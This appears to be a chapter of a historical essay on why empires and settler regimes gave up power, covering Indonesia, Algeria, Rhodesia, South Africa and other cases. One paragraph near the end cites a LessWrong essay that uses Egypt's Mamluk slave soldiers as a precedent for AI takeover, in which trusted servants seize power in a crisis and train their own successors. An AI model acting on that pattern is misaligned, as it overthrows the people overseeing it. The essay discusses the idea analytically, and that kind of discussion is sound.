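The Belgian Congo is an extreme case, because Belgium left to avoid a war that had not started. In 1955 a Belgian academic, Jef van Bilsen, proposed a thirty-year plan for the colony's independence, and many Belgians were outraged that he wanted to go so fast. Riots in the capital, Leopoldville, killed dozens of Africans in January 1959. A year later the government agreed to leave on 30 June 1960. Ministers had been watching France struggle in Algeria, and the Belgian constitution allowed only volunteers to serve in the colony's defence. When rebels killed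 several hundred settlers in Angola in 1961, Portugal, which was poorer than Belgium, sent an army and stayed for fourteen years.

So resistance explains why rulers had to make a decision, but much less about what they decided.

### American pressure on the Netherlands

Outside pressure best explains the Dutch retreat from Indonesia. Nationalists led by Sukarno declared independence in August 1945, two days after the surrender of Japan, which had occupied the islands. The Dutch government wanted the colony back. The Dutch economists J. B. D. Derksen and Jan Tinbergen estimated in 1945 that it had supplied about 14 percent of the Netherlands' national income before the war, and many people feared ruin without it.

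The Dutch launched two large offensives. In July 1947 they seized the most valuable plantations and oilfields on Java and Sumatra. On 19 December 1948 they took Yogyakarta, the republic's capital, and captured Sukarno and most of his government. By then they had about 150,000 troops in the islands, many of them conscripts. The republican army broke up into guerrilla units and kept attacking roads, plantations and small garrisons.

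The Americans had at first given the Dutch wide latitude because they wanted a strong Netherlands in Western Europe. That changed after September 1948, when the republic crushed a communist rising at Madiun on Java and showed that it could be an anti-communist partner. Three days after the attack on Yogyakarta, Washington suspended Marshall Plan aid to the Dutch administration in Indonesia. In January 1949 the UN Security Council called for the release of the prisoners and a transfer of sovereignty by July 1950. Some American senators wanted to stop aid to the Netherlands itself. At the end of March, Secretary of State Dean Acheson warned the Dutch foreign minister, Dirk Stikker, that the Netherlands could expect no military aid while the dispute continued.

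In May 1949 the Dutch agreed to release the republic's leaders and let them return to Yogyakarta. They transferred sovereignty on 27 December. About 5,000 soldiers on the Dutch side and perhaps 100,000 Indonesians had died.

The Dutch government still valued the colony highly when it gave way. In the earlier rule for a ruler's decision, b and L were as high as ever, but the Americans raised f beyond what the Dutch could bear. If any retreat on the list happened without a loss of will, this one did. However, Washington's threat worked quickly partly because the second offensive had already failed. The Dutch had captured the enemy government but still could not control the countryside. If the guerrillas had collapsed in January 1949, the Americans would have had less reason to press the Dutch, who would have had less reason to listen.

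American pressure was also uneven. Washington paid for most of the French war in Indochina and put little pressure on Portugal after 1961. The encyclopedia article cites a theory that a dominant economic power opposes other countries' empires because it can reach their markets more cheaply without colonies of its own. That may explain a general American preference, but the American government set it aside whenever it needed an ally against communism. Even so, a newer book, *Rethinking the End of Empire*, treats great powers and self-interested local elites as central to decolonisation. The Indonesian republic got American help by suppressing communists, which fits that account well.

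### The loss of legitimacy

In December 1960 the UN General Assembly voted 89 to 0 that colonialism should end quickly and unconditionally. Britain, France, Portugal, Belgium and the United States were among the nine countries that abstained rather than vote against it.

If foreign rule had become indefensible everywhere, rulers would have had to leave regardless of how hard it was to stay. According to the encyclopedia article, much depended on whether people saw a territory as a colony. Overseas possessions of European states counted as colonies, but places such as Wales, Armenia and Eritrea usually did not. People in territories seen as colonies won foreign support more easily, and their rulers could not use as much force against them without embarrassment. Ethiopia annexed Eritrea in 1962, two years after the UN vote, and Eritreans fought about thirty years for independence, with little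 help from newly independent African governments.

Foreign rule's loss of legitimacy explains why so many empires ended within one generation, but it is less useful for explaining differences within an empire. *Fight or Flight*, a Military History Matters review of a book by the historian Martin Thomas, notes that Britain came to see India as impossible to police and no longer worth holding, but fought to keep Cyprus because it still had a place in British strategy. Foreign rule was equally illegitimate in both places.

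A loss of legitimacy also has to affect what people think or do before it can weaken an empire. It can encourage people in a colony to rebel, foreign governments to object, or ministers at home to doubt their own policy. The ministers' doubt is the change in elite opinion described in earlier sections, so the loss of legitimacy and the loss of will are partly the same events.

### Why resolve is hard to measure

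The political scientist Joshua Kertzer argues in *Resolve in International Politics* (2016) that scholars in his field often infer resolve from the outcomes it is supposed to explain, and then cannot tell whether it explains anything. Any retreat can be explained this way after the fact. Because France left Algeria, one could infer that its resolve had failed, and because Portugal stayed until 1974, that its resolve had lasted longer.

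People fighting wars have the same difficulty. American planners in Vietnam assumed that North Vietnam would give up after a certain level of losses. John Mueller, in *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam* (1980), estimated that the communist side lost between 2.5 and 3 percent of its prewar population in battle and kept fighting. Very few countries in any war since 1816 had accepted such losses, so the planners could not have learned North Vietnam's limit from earlier wars.

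Kertzer defines resolve as steadfastness of purpose, meaning how firmly someone keeps to an intention despite the temptation to back down. This history has used "will" more broadly, to mean the willingness to go on bearing the burdens of empire. The difference matters because a ruler can decide that a colony is no longer worth having without being weak. De Gaulle showed a great deal of resolve by Kertzer's definition, since he stuck to his decision to leave Algeria through barricades, a generals' revolt and several attempts to kill him. Caetano never lost his resolve, but soldiers removed him from power. The Dutch cabinet comes closest to the ordinary picture of a ruler who wanted to hold on and gave way under pressure, but the pressure came from Washington.

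In a talk, Kertzer (2019) describes trying to measure resolve independently of outcomes. He ran a laboratory experiment and a survey experiment on a national sample of Americans, varying the details of an imagined military intervention and measuring people's general traits, such as patience and attitudes to risk, with non-political questions. He then studied military interventions by great powers between 1946 and 2003, again measuring the stakes and the leaders' dispositions separately from the result. Resolve still mattered, and it depended on a combination of the stakes and the people. This is reasonable evidence that resolve is a real cause, but most of those interventions were much shorter than colonial rule, and the leaders did not have to consider settlers or a century of national history.

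For the end of empire, the best substitute is evidence from before the decision: the French polls of 1956, the Politburo minutes, and the British forecast of 1957.

### When colonies became independent

The sociologist David Strang applied event-history analysis to the question. This method follows every colony year by year and calculates the rate at which the remaining ones become independent. If 4 of 80 dependent territories become independent in one year, the rate is 5 percent. If 16 of the remaining 76 do so the next year, it rises to 21 percent. The researcher then looks at which factors the rate varies with.

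Strang (1991), in *Global Patterns of Decolonization, 1500-1987*, found that the rate of decolonization in the Western overseas empires varied greatly between historical periods, but hardly at all with how long a colony had been under foreign rule. Britain had held Jamaica since 1655 and Uganda since 1894, and both became independent in 1962. The finding counts against the old idea that colonies become independent once they have matured. Strang concludes that the main causes lay outside the colonies, and names the presence of a dominant power, the rise of anticolonial ideas, and the spread of independence from one colony to another.

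He is a little too quick to infer outside causes. A colony's age is a poor measure of what was happening inside it, since nationalist parties grew in old and new colonies alike after 1940. The outside causes he names also changed at about the same time as the rulers were becoming poorer and less confident, so timing alone cannot separate their effects.

Strang also connects the timing to politics in the metropole. *British and French political institutions and the patterning of decolonization* (1994) argues that wider citizenship at home promoted decolonization abroad. Once a state claimed to represent its people, it had to either admit the colonized as equals or explain why it would not. Britain and France were unwilling to admit them and found it distasteful to crush movements that used British and French political ideas. His *The Inner Incompatibility of Empire and Nation* extends the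 argument to the United States and adds that such metropoles set up colonial legislatures in which people could demand independence. Raymond Aron's objection that integrating Algeria would put a large bloc of Algerian deputies in the French parliament illustrates the difficulty of admitting the colonized as equals.

*The Rise of the Nation-State across the World* (Wimmer and Feinstein, 2010) disputes part of this. It followed the territories of 145 present-day states from 1816 until each became a nation-state. A territory was more likely to become one when a shift in power let local nationalists overthrow or take over the old regime, and when neighbouring territories or others in the same empire had recently done so. The growing worldwide prestige of the nation-state did not predict when particular territories changed. Strang also found that independence spread from colony to colony, so that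 is the most secure of his three findings. It also fits the failure of the British forecast of 1957.

Power can shift because nationalists grow stronger or because the ruler grows weaker, and Wimmer and Feinstein's result does not depend on which.

### Which rulers went to war

Goldsmith and He (2008), in *Letting go without a fight*, studied when imperial powers fought their colonies on the way to independence, using cases from 1900 to 1994. Democratic powers were significantly less likely to do so. The colony's own political institutions made no significant difference.

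They attribute the effect mainly to limits on the executive, such as the need for parliament's consent, and much less to mass politics or party competition. This fits poorly with the claim that voters wore out their governments. They also found that an empire in decline was less likely to fight its colonies, while a colony nearly as strong as its ruler was more likely to end up in a war. The result on decline supports the idea that rulers left as their means shrank, though rulers would avoid a war whether they expected to lose or no longer cared.

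Democracies still fought colonial wars repeatedly, as Ravlo, Gleditsch and Dorussen (2003) acknowledge in *Colonial War and the Democratic Peace*. Britain, France and the Netherlands were all democracies when they fought theirs after 1945. A lower risk of war can still mean several wars when a few democracies own most of the world's colonies.

Limits on the executive can also make retreat harder. In *Ending Empire*, Spruyt compares Britain, France and the Netherlands, and argues that divided governments give hard-liners more chances to veto concessions, which makes violent conflict more likely. British governments usually had a secure majority and one party to manage, and neither settlers nor generals could bring them down. French governments before 1958 were coalitions that lasted months, and Algeria's settlers had their own deputies. The Dutch government needed a two-thirds majority in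 parliament to transfer sovereignty over Indonesia. To get it, ministers left western New Guinea out of the transfer, and the Netherlands held that territory until 1962, when the Americans pressed it to leave there too.

Spruyt and Goldsmith and He describe different checks on a government, which may be why they seem to contradict each other. A parliament that can refuse money for a new war makes it harder to fight, whereas a coalition partner who can refuse to let a colony go makes it harder to leave. In Algeria, the Assembly gave the French government special powers to fight by a large majority. Settlers and the army blocked withdrawal until de Gaulle's new constitution and the conscripts' refusal to join the generals' revolt removed that obstacle. If this reading is right, French domestic politics prolonged the war more than it shortened it.

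According to a 2006 review of *Ending Empire*, Spruyt also applies his theory to the Soviet breakup. Hard-liners tried to stop the new union treaty in August 1991, as he would expect, but their veto failed because soldiers would not enforce it.

Michael Burleigh, in a history of these wars reviewed by The American Conservative, credits Britain with avoiding long, costly wars that embittered politics at home. Some of Britain's wars were long, with Malaya lasting twelve years and Kenya about eight, but relatively few Britons died in Britain's wars, and no party in London depended on continuing them.

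### Does strategy explain more than will?

Andrew Mack argued that the stronger side loses because it has less at stake. The main statistical challenge to this argument is Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001). He argues that strong states often convince themselves that a distant war is vital, as Britain did in South Africa in 1899 because it thought the sea route to India was at risk. He adds that Mack's argument cannot explain why some of these wars end quickly, or why weak sides have won more often over time even though the balance of power stayed equally lopsided.

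His own explanation is that the outcome depends on whether the two sides use the same kind of strategy. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's armed forces. An indirect one attacks the enemy's will, which for a weak side means guerrilla warfare and for a strong side usually means brutality against civilians, including bombing them. When both sides use the same kind, the stronger one should win quickly. When they use different kinds, the strong side can't use its advantage effectively, the war drags on, and political pressure grows at home.

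He classified about 170 wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other. He measured power by population and armed forces, and halved the strong side's total to allow for its other commitments. The strong side won 76 percent of the wars in which the two sides' strategies matched and 37 percent of those in which they did not. Wars with matching strategies lasted 2.7 years on average, and the others lasted 4.9. He counted stalemates as defeats for the strong side, which makes weak sides look somewhat more successful than they were.

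These differences are large, but they don't explain the trend over time very well. A simple calculation shows this by holding the weak side's chance of winning at Arreguín-Toft's averages, 24 percent when strategies matched and 63 percent when they didn't, and letting only the mix of wars change. The last column gives the share of wars that weak sides actually won, from his book of the same name, which has a slightly larger sample.

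| Period | Wars with unlike strategies | Weak side's expected wins | Weak side's actual wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 6% | 26% | 12% |
| 1850–99 | 10% | 28% | 21% |
| 1900–49 | 16% | 30% | 35% |
| 1950–99 | 22% | 33% | 51% |

The changing mix of strategies accounts for about 7 of the roughly 39 percentage points of the rise. These figures are approximate because the samples differ a little and the last group has only 43 wars, but the gap is too large for that to explain. Something else was making strong states lose after 1950, possibly nationalism, foreign support for rebels or weaker resolve.

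The theory also doesn't cover what happens after the fighting. By its definitions, the French army in Algeria used an indirect strategy against the guerrillas, through torture and the camps. Strong sides usually win when both sides fight indirectly, and by 1960 the French army had largely beaten the guerrillas. Britain did much the same in Kenya, with the same military result. Both countries then left. Strategy helps to explain who won the fighting, but not why winning made so little difference.

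### Deaths, drafts and public support

If governments left because their own people turned against a war, deaths should reduce public support, conscription should strengthen that effect, and lower support should change policy. Researchers have tested these links mostly in the United States.

In *Trends in Popular Support for the Wars in Korea and Vietnam* (1971), Mueller compared polls that asked Americans whether each war had been a mistake. He found that support dropped by about 15 percentage points each time total casualties grew tenfold, so it fell as much between 1,000 and 10,000 casualties as between 10,000 and 100,000. People who were doubtful to begin with turned against the war early, and the rest were harder to shift. The share of Americans who said that sending troops to Vietnam had not been a mistake fell from 61 percent in August 1965 to 28 percent in May 1971.

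French support for crushing the Algerian rebellion rose between 1956 and 1957 while conscripts were dying, probably because the army seemed to be winning. Under Mueller's formula, support could only have fallen, because total casualties can only rise. Scott Gartner and Gary Segura, in *War, Casualties, and Public Opinion* (1998), found that recent deaths mattered more than the total when losses were mounting quickly, and the total mattered more when they slowed. In *Success Matters* (2005), a study of American opinion on the war in Iraq, Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler found that people tolerated casualties much better when they expected the war to succeed. In the terms of the earlier rule, w depends on p, since each death reduces support more when victory looks unlikely.

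Adam Berinsky doubts that most people keep count of war deaths. In *Assuming the Costs of War* (2007), he found that many Americans did not know how many soldiers had died in Iraq, and that telling them the right number changed their opinions very little. They mostly followed their own party's politicians, and opposition grew when the parties' leaders divided. This supports Mack's view that a split within the elite does more damage than general war-weariness. It also fits France in 1956, when the main parties backed the war and the reservists' protests soon faded.

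The evidence on conscription is better, because researchers could use experiments. Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky, in *Drafting Support for War* (2011), told some randomly chosen Americans that an imagined war would involve a draft and others that volunteers would fight it. The prospect of a draft lowered support, and the pattern across respondents suggested that self-interest was the reason. They repeated the result in several settings. Douglas Kriner and Francis Shen reproduced part of it in *Conscription, Inequality, and Partisan Support for War* (2016), using a scenario about defending South Korea. A draft reduced support among Democrats but not among Republicans, and the drop was smaller when the draft would spread the sacrifice more equally.

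From December 1969, the US government drafted young men for the Vietnam War in an order set by drawing birthdays at random. Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker's *Caught in the Draft* (2011) compared men from the high-school class of 1965 who had taken college-preparatory courses. Those whose birthdays made them likely to be called up turned more strongly against the war and towards the Democrats, and the difference was still visible decades later. Because the order was random, it is hard to explain the difference by anything except the draft.

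Conscription probably reduces support for war, but it may not change policy. The French government sent conscripts to Algeria in 1956 despite public opposition. Fear of conscription may have had more effect where governments had not yet sent conscripts, as in Indochina in 1954, or could not send them, as in the Belgian Congo.

In *The War-Weariness Hypothesis* (1986), Jack Levy and T. Clifton Morgan tested the broader idea that war tires a country out, so that a great power that has just fought is less likely to fight again soon. They looked at great powers over nearly five centuries and found little support for it. France fits their result, since its war in Algeria began less than four months after its war in Indochina ended. Their test concerns starting new wars, however, and the imperial powers were mostly deciding whether to continue old ones. It still counts against the idea that Europeans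 had become tired of fighting in general. In 1982, fourteen years after announcing that it would leave its bases east of Suez, Britain sent a fleet 8,000 miles to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina, though the islanders wanted to stay British and the war lasted only ten weeks.

### Rating the four strands

The table rates how much money, casualties, domestic politics and elite opinion each contributed to the retreats. "Strong" means the ruler would probably not have left when it did without that pressure. "Some" means the pressure affected the timing or the terms, and "weak" means there is little sign it affected either. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above and in the earlier sections, and other readers could reasonably move many of them by one step.

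Casualties are not rated strong for any retreat. That may underrate them, because British, Belgian and French ministers sometimes withdrew to avoid deaths they expected, and a table like this puts that fear under elite opinion. Elite opinion is rated strong most often, in the French retreat from Algeria, the British withdrawals from Africa and all three Soviet retreats. It is also the easiest strand to infer from the outcome, so those ratings deserve the most suspicion. In Portugal, junior officers lost the will to continue, while the regime's leaders never changed their minds.

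Loss of will in some form seems to explain the timing of most of these retreats, though much less in Indonesia and only partly in India and Indochina. It does not explain why so many peoples demanded independence at the same time, or why no ruler later found it acceptable to take a colony back.

| Retreat | Money | Casualties | Domestic politics | Elite opinion | Main cause outside these four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
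| Britain: South Asia and Palestine, 1947–48 | Some | Weak | Some | Some | Indians stopped cooperating; no settlement in Palestine |
| Britain: Africa, 1957–64 | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong | Each colony's independence encouraged the next |
| Britain: Aden and east of Suez, 1966–71 | Strong | Weak | Some | Some | Arab nationalism in Aden |
| Netherlands: Indonesia, 1949 | Strong, through American aid | Weak | Weak; it mostly delayed the exit | Weak | American pressure and guerrilla resistance |
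| France: Indochina, 1954 | Weak; the United States paid most of the cost | Some | Some | Some | Defeat at Dien Bien Phu |
| Belgium: Congo, 1960 | Weak | Weak; ministers feared a war | Some | Some | Riots, and the example of neighbouring colonies |
| France: Algeria, 1962 | Some | Some | Strong, first against leaving and later for it | Strong | Continued Algerian resistance |
| Portugal: Africa, 1974–75 | Weak | Some, through repeated tours | Strong, through the army | Some | Guerrilla gains in Guinea |
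| Soviet Union: Afghanistan, 1989 | Weak | Some | Weak | Strong | Rebels the army could not eliminate |
| Soviet Union: Eastern Europe, 1989 | Some | Weak | Weak | Strong | Mass protest once people expected no Soviet intervention |
| Soviet Union: the republics, 1991 | Some | Weak | Strong, above all in Russia | Strong | National movements spreading between republics |

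## What happened where the rulers had no home country to return to?

When a home country gave up a territory, its soldiers and officials could go home. Some settlers, however, ruled a territory for themselves, with no home country behind them. If empires ended mainly because people in a distant home country no longer wanted to rule, these settlers should have kept power longer, perhaps permanently.

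### Mack's exception

In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, Andrew Mack argues that settlers are fiercely loyal to their home country until they think it is about to desert them. Then they may try to break away and rule alone. The Algerian settlers tried and failed because the French army turned against them. White Rhodesians succeeded in 1965 because Britain sent no troops, though it protested and imposed sanctions.

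Mack thinks that once settlers successfully break from the metropole, both sides are fighting for survival, as in a civil war, and restraints on force are "almost completely absent". He expected settler governments in Rhodesia, South Africa and Israel, which would debate how to fight but not whether to, to be harder to beat than much stronger metropoles.

In the earlier rule, a ruler stays for another year while pV + b + L is at least f + wd. Mack's exception changes only L, the value of what the ruler would lose by leaving. At w = 3, with L = 0, the reasons to stay came to 12 and the costs to 15, so the ruler left. Suppose that rulers who gave up power would lose their farms, jobs and possibly their lives, so that L = 50. The reasons to stay are now 62 against the same costs of 15, and the costs would have to more than quadruple before the ruler chose to go. Even with no chance of victory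 (p = 0), the reasons to stay are 52, so insurgents can no longer win by making the war look endless.

The rule assumes that the ruler is able to keep fighting, but a small settler state may run out of men or money while it still wants to fight. L can also change, because it depends on what the rulers expect to happen to them afterwards and whether they have anywhere else to live. Mack noted that talk of a settler breakaway in Mozambique in 1974 disappeared as whites left in large numbers for Portugal and South Africa.

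### Rhodesia

Southern Rhodesia had governed itself since 1923 under an almost entirely white electorate, although whites were only about 5 percent of the population. Britain refused to grant independence without progress towards majority rule, so the prime minister, Ian Smith, declared independence on 11 November 1965. According to *Counter-insurgency in Rhodesia* (Cilliers, 1985), Smith was fully confident that his party, the Rhodesian Front, could keep the white minority in power indefinitely.

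For seven years he seemed to be right. The security forces killed or captured most of the guerrillas who crossed from Zambia in the 1960s, the economy grew despite sanctions, and white immigrants arrived. Serious fighting began in December 1972. Guerrillas of ZANLA, the army of one of the two main nationalist movements, had spent months winning over villagers in the north-east, and the government's informers there suddenly had nothing to report.

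The government's response fits Mack's prediction about restraint. From January 1973 officials could punish whole communities for helping the guerrillas. The army cleared people from strips of land along the border and treated anyone it found there as a target. In July 1975 a minister, P. K. van der Byl, told parliament that as far as he was concerned, "the more curfew breakers that are shot the better". A January 1978 poster warned the people of one district that anyone who went near high ground, and any child found outside the village area, would be shot. The government eventually moved about 750,000 rural Africans into more than 200 guarded villages.

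But France and Britain had moved even more people in Algeria and Kenya, and their forces had killed and tortured prisoners. Rhodesian methods were not clearly harsher, but Rhodesia lacked an effective opposition to them among its voters. In 1974 about 77 percent of white voters supported Smith's party.

More than 20,000 people died in the war, most of them Africans. The security forces lost more than 1,000 men, many of them black, and guerrillas killed nearly 500 white civilians. Even relative to a white population of about 270,000, white losses were small compared with those of most peoples who have fought for survival.

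The call-up was a heavier burden on most white families. The historian Luise White describes how it grew in *Other People's Sons*. Young white men served four and a half months at independence in 1965, nine by 1972 and eighteen by the end of 1976. From 1978 reservists under 38 could be called up for as many as 190 days a year, and half of the younger ones didn't report. In 1979 the government summoned men between 50 and 60 to guard the towns, and about a fifth came forward.

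The state did little to make men report for service. Ignoring a call-up notice was not illegal, and officials feared that stricter rules would drive families out of the country. Businesses complained that they were losing their staff, while the police said they lacked the weapons, radios and vehicles to use the men they already had. The army knew that young men were telling each other they would risk their lives for the country but not for Smith's party. The writer Peter Godwin's father told him to serve, but only to hold the line while the politicians negotiated.

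This is hard to reconcile with whites believing they had no alternative. Most white adults were immigrants, and many could move to South Africa or Britain, although currency rules let them take very little money. In 1977 and again in 1978, over 10,000 more whites left than arrived. L was very high for the government, which would cease to exist, but much lower for an electrician who could find work in Durban.

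Brownell (2008), in *Rhodesia's War of Numbers*, argues that the white population's small size and high turnover directly caused the collapse, and that historians have wrongly treated them as by-products of the fighting. He is probably right that they made the state fragile from the beginning. However, white emigration was heaviest after 1975, when the war spread and the call-up lengthened, so it is difficult to say how many people would have left in peacetime.

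Whites also depended on Africans to fight for them. *Lessons for Contemporary Counterinsurgencies* (Hoffman, Taw and Arnold, 1991) reports that almost 70 percent of the armed forces and 75 percent of the police were black. The government could have recruited more, but it reserved nearly all the senior ranks for whites, so the supply of white officers limited the size of the army. *Conscription in Rhodesia* adds that the government was reluctant to conscript black men partly because it doubted their reliability. When it called some up in 1979, many did not report for duty.

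### The neighbour that replaced the metropole

Rhodesia had no coast. After Mozambique became independent in 1975, its new government let ZANLA operate along the whole eastern border, and in 1976 it closed the border to Rhodesian trade. Nearly all of Rhodesia's oil, weapons and exports then had to pass through South Africa.

South Africa had sent police to help fight the guerrillas since 1967. But its prime minister, John Vorster, wanted better relations with the black governments to his north and came to see Smith as an obstacle. He withdrew the police in 1975, and in 1976 South Africa held up rail traffic and restricted supplies of fuel and ammunition. That September, after meeting Vorster and the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, Smith announced that he accepted majority rule within two years, though he had said earlier that year that it would not come in a thousand years.

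Vorster's pressure worked much as Washington's had on the Dutch in Indonesia. Smith's electorate had not turned against him, and Vorster did not need to persuade it. *The Rhodesian Insurgency* (Pinkston 2005), a paper by an American army officer, concludes that South Africa's political goals determined the outcome of the whole war. That explains the 1976 announcement well, but it is less convincing for the next three years, when the whites kept losing ground even though South Africa was still supplying Rhodesia.

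By December 1978 the war was costing a million dollars a day, and Hoffman and colleagues cite a 610 percent rise in defence spending over six years. The guerrillas were recruiting fighters faster than the army could kill them. The army won most of its battles, but the number of guerrillas inside the country had grown from about 145 at the end of 1973 to around 10,000, and by late 1979 most of Rhodesia was under martial law. A history from the U.S. Department of Defense (2023) is therefore too generous to the army when it says that the army essentially won the military conflict and that international isolation caused the government's political defeat.

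Smith tried to settle with moderate African leaders. In January 1979, 85 percent of the whites who voted accepted a constitution that gave Africans a majority in parliament, and Bishop Abel Muzorewa became prime minister that June. Foreign governments refused to recognize him, and the guerrillas kept fighting. The parties reached an agreement at Lancaster House in London in December 1979. It reserved 20 of the 100 seats in parliament for whites for at least seven years and protected their land from compulsory redistribution for ten. Robert Mugabe, the leader of ZANLA's party, won the election, and Zimbabwe became independent in April 1980.

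### South Africa

White South Africans came closer to Mack's description. They numbered about five million by 1990, around one person in seven, and the Afrikaners among them, whose families had been there for up to three centuries, had no European state to go back to. The white government had the strongest army in the region and had secretly built six nuclear bombs. The guerrillas of the African National Congress (ANC) never threatened to defeat it, but the government gave up power through negotiations between 1990 and 1994.

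South Africa's white economy depended on black workers. Under apartheid, the system of racial separation and white rule, most black people could not live in a city without an official pass. An employer could get rid of a union activist by having the activist's pass confiscated, and the authorities would then banish the worker to a distant rural area. This kept wages low, but the mines and factories were still run by workers who had strong reasons to disrupt them.

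Black workers in South Africa held a wave of strikes in the early 1970s. After the police shot schoolchildren in Soweto in 1976, protests spread to other black townships. The government legalized black trade unions in 1979, hoping to control them, but the unions used their new rights to demand the vote. Township residents revolted again from mid-1984 to mid-1986. The government ended that uprising by declaring a national state of emergency and arresting tens of thousands of people.

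Meanwhile foreign banks had lost confidence. At the end of July 1985, days after the government declared an emergency in part of South Africa, Chase Manhattan decided not to renew its short-term loans, and other banks followed. The currency fell sharply in August after President P. W. Botha gave a defiant speech instead of announcing the reforms investors had expected. The government closed the markets for several days and froze repayments on about $14 billion of the country's roughly $24 billion of foreign debt. For the rest of the decade South Africa had to send out more capital than it received, which held back investment and growth. It could survive this for years, but each new wave of repression made foreign lenders and governments less willing to help.

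In September 1985 the chairman of Anglo American, South Africa's largest company, flew to Zambia with other businessmen to meet the exiled leaders of the ANC. In *Forging Democracy from Below*, the political scientist Elisabeth Wood (2000) used interviews with both sides and economic statistics to explain why such businessmen changed their minds. She separates South Africa's owners of mines, factories and farms, most of them English-speaking, from the mainly Afrikaner politicians and officials who ran the state. For decades the owners supported the state because it supplied them with cheap, obedient workers.

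In her account, the unrest destroyed the value of this bargain. The government could contain it by force but couldn't end it, so the owners kept losing income to strikes, boycotts and sanctions. Many of them decided they would do better under a democracy that protected property than under a regime that could no longer deliver labour peace. They pressed the politicians to negotiate, which strengthened the government's moderates against its hard-liners. Black workers and white owners also needed each other to produce anything, so both would gain from a settlement. In the settlement, the ANC gained the vote and accepted a market economy, while the owners accepted majority rule and kept their wealth under constitutional protection.

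Wood's *An Insurgent Path to Democracy* applies the same argument to El Salvador, where an elite that had long relied on death squads to control farm labour made peace with left-wing guerrillas in 1992. This is helpful evidence because El Salvador had neither apartheid nor comparable sanctions. But both transitions came at the end of the Cold War, which is another explanation for why elites in both countries became less afraid of the left at about the same time. It is also hard to tell how much the businessmen influenced the South African government, which had often ignored them.

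Resistance to conscription did less to change policy in South Africa than it had in Rhodesia. White men had to serve two years from 1977, followed by regular camps, and some patrolled the townships from 1984. The End Conscription Campaign organized against the draft until the government banned its activities in 1988. Official figures showed that 7,589 men failed to report in January 1985, compared with 1,596 in all of 1984, though many of the 7,589 were students who had valid deferments. The government then stopped publishing the numbers. It still had enough soldiers to suppress the township uprising when it was at its worst in 1986.

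South Africa also governed Namibia, where it had fought guerrillas since 1966 and could withdraw to its own territory. In 1988, after heavy fighting against Cuban and Angolan troops across the border, it agreed to leave, and Namibia became independent in March 1990. The white government thus agreed to give up Namibia before it agreed to give up power at home, as a difference in L would predict. But the gap was only a few years, and the fear of losing white conscripts in Angola probably also mattered.

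### Making it safer to give up power

President F. W. de Klerk legalized the ANC in February 1990 and released its leader, Nelson Mandela, nine days later. The Berlin Wall had opened the previous November, and de Klerk later said the collapse of communism had made the step easier, because he no longer feared the ANC would bring in Soviet influence. Negotiators then agreed to guarantee property, protect the pensions and jobs of white civil servants, and form a coalition government for up to five years.

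These guarantees reduced L. In the earlier example with w = 3 and L = 50, the ruler would stay until L fell below 3, which would require almost complete reassurance. But if strikes and sanctions also turn the yearly benefit of ruling from a gain of 2 into a loss of 10, the reasons to stay become 10 − 10 + L, and the ruler gives up power once L falls below 15. Because unrest had made white rule less profitable, the negotiations did not have to remove almost all fear of its end.

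On 17 March 1992 de Klerk asked white voters whether they wanted the negotiations to continue, and 69 percent said yes. He had called the vote because his party had just lost a by-election to opponents of reform. His supporters warned that a "no" would bring back sanctions and violence. The result shows that most whites preferred a settlement to continued isolation, but the vote came two years after the government changed course, so it did not cause the change.

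White South Africans could also give up control of the state and keep their homes, farms and companies, and most did. A metropole does not have that choice. France could not give Algeria independence and remain there on the old terms, and most of its settlers fled.

### Settlers who became the majority

Settlers in the United States and Australia never faced this choice. Disease, killing and the loss of land reduced the indigenous populations while immigrants kept arriving. By the time opinion in either country began to turn against what settlers had done, too few indigenous people were left to take back the state by voting, striking or fighting.

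| Country | Original population's share | Settlers' need for its labour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodesia, 1970s | About 95% | High, including in the army | Majority rule, 1980 |
| South Africa, 1990 | About 75% | High | Majority rule, 1994 |
| United States, 1900 | About 0.3% | Very low | Settler rule continued |
| Australia, 1901 | About 2–3% | Low, except on northern cattle stations | Settler rule continued |

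The American settlers also broke with a home country that had tried to restrain them. In 1763 Britain forbade colonists to settle west of the Appalachian Mountains, partly to avoid expensive wars with the peoples living there. Colonists resented the ban, and after independence in 1783 the new government had much less reason to enforce a similar one. This fits Mack's claim that settlers fight with fewer restraints once they are independent, although British governments had also often failed to protect indigenous people.

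Settlers in the United States and Australia mostly wanted land. They could get labour from enslaved Africans in the United States, convicts in Australia, and free immigrants in both, so the original inhabitants had little power to gain by withholding their own. The Australian cattle stations were an exception because they relied on Aboriginal stockmen. In 1966 Gurindji workers walked off the Wave Hill station in the Northern Territory, and they stayed away until the government returned part of their land in 1975. They won land but not control of the state, because they were a tiny minority of Australian voters.

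Numbers and labour varied together across all four countries, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more. Australian courts and governments have recognized native title since 1992, and Americans have apologized for many past policies, but no one in power in either country has considered giving the whole country back. A lack of remorse therefore does not explain why their rulers stayed.

### The Mamluks of Egypt

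The Mamluks, whose name means "owned", ruled Egypt for 267 years with no home country and no settler population. Muslim rulers bought boys from outside the Islamic world, mostly Kipchak Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea and later Circassians from the Caucasus. The rulers converted the boys to Islam, trained them for years as cavalry, and then freed them to serve as an elite army. In 1250, during a war against French crusaders, Mamluk officers murdered the new sultan of Egypt and took power.

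A Mamluk's son was not supposed to become a Mamluk, because he was born free and a Muslim. Some sons still inherited the throne, and one family held it for most of a century, but the army renewed itself mainly by buying more boys. When the Black Death killed a large part of Egypt's population in the 1340s, including many Mamluks, their commanders bought replacements at the slave markets. In the rule's terms, w was low because the dead had no families in Egypt who could vote or protest, and L was very large because the Mamluks had no country to retire to.

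An essay on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss the risks of AI, offers the Mamluks, Egypt's slave soldiers, as a precedent for AI takeover. Their owners trained them to be loyal and relied on them more and more, until the Mamluks overthrew them in a crisis and took over the training of their own successors. The parallel is better for how the Mamluks seized power than for how they ruled afterward, because they still lived off the taxes of Egyptian peasants, and AI rulers might not need human taxpayers.

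The Mamluks depended on peasants, but this did not bring them down the way dependence on workers helped to bring down apartheid. They crushed a large revolt by Arab tribes in the 1250s, and no later rising came close to removing them. Peasants scattered across thousands of villages could not stop the economy the way South African miners and factory workers could. Few people then believed that foreign rule was wrong in itself, and no foreign bank or government punished the Mamluks for repression.

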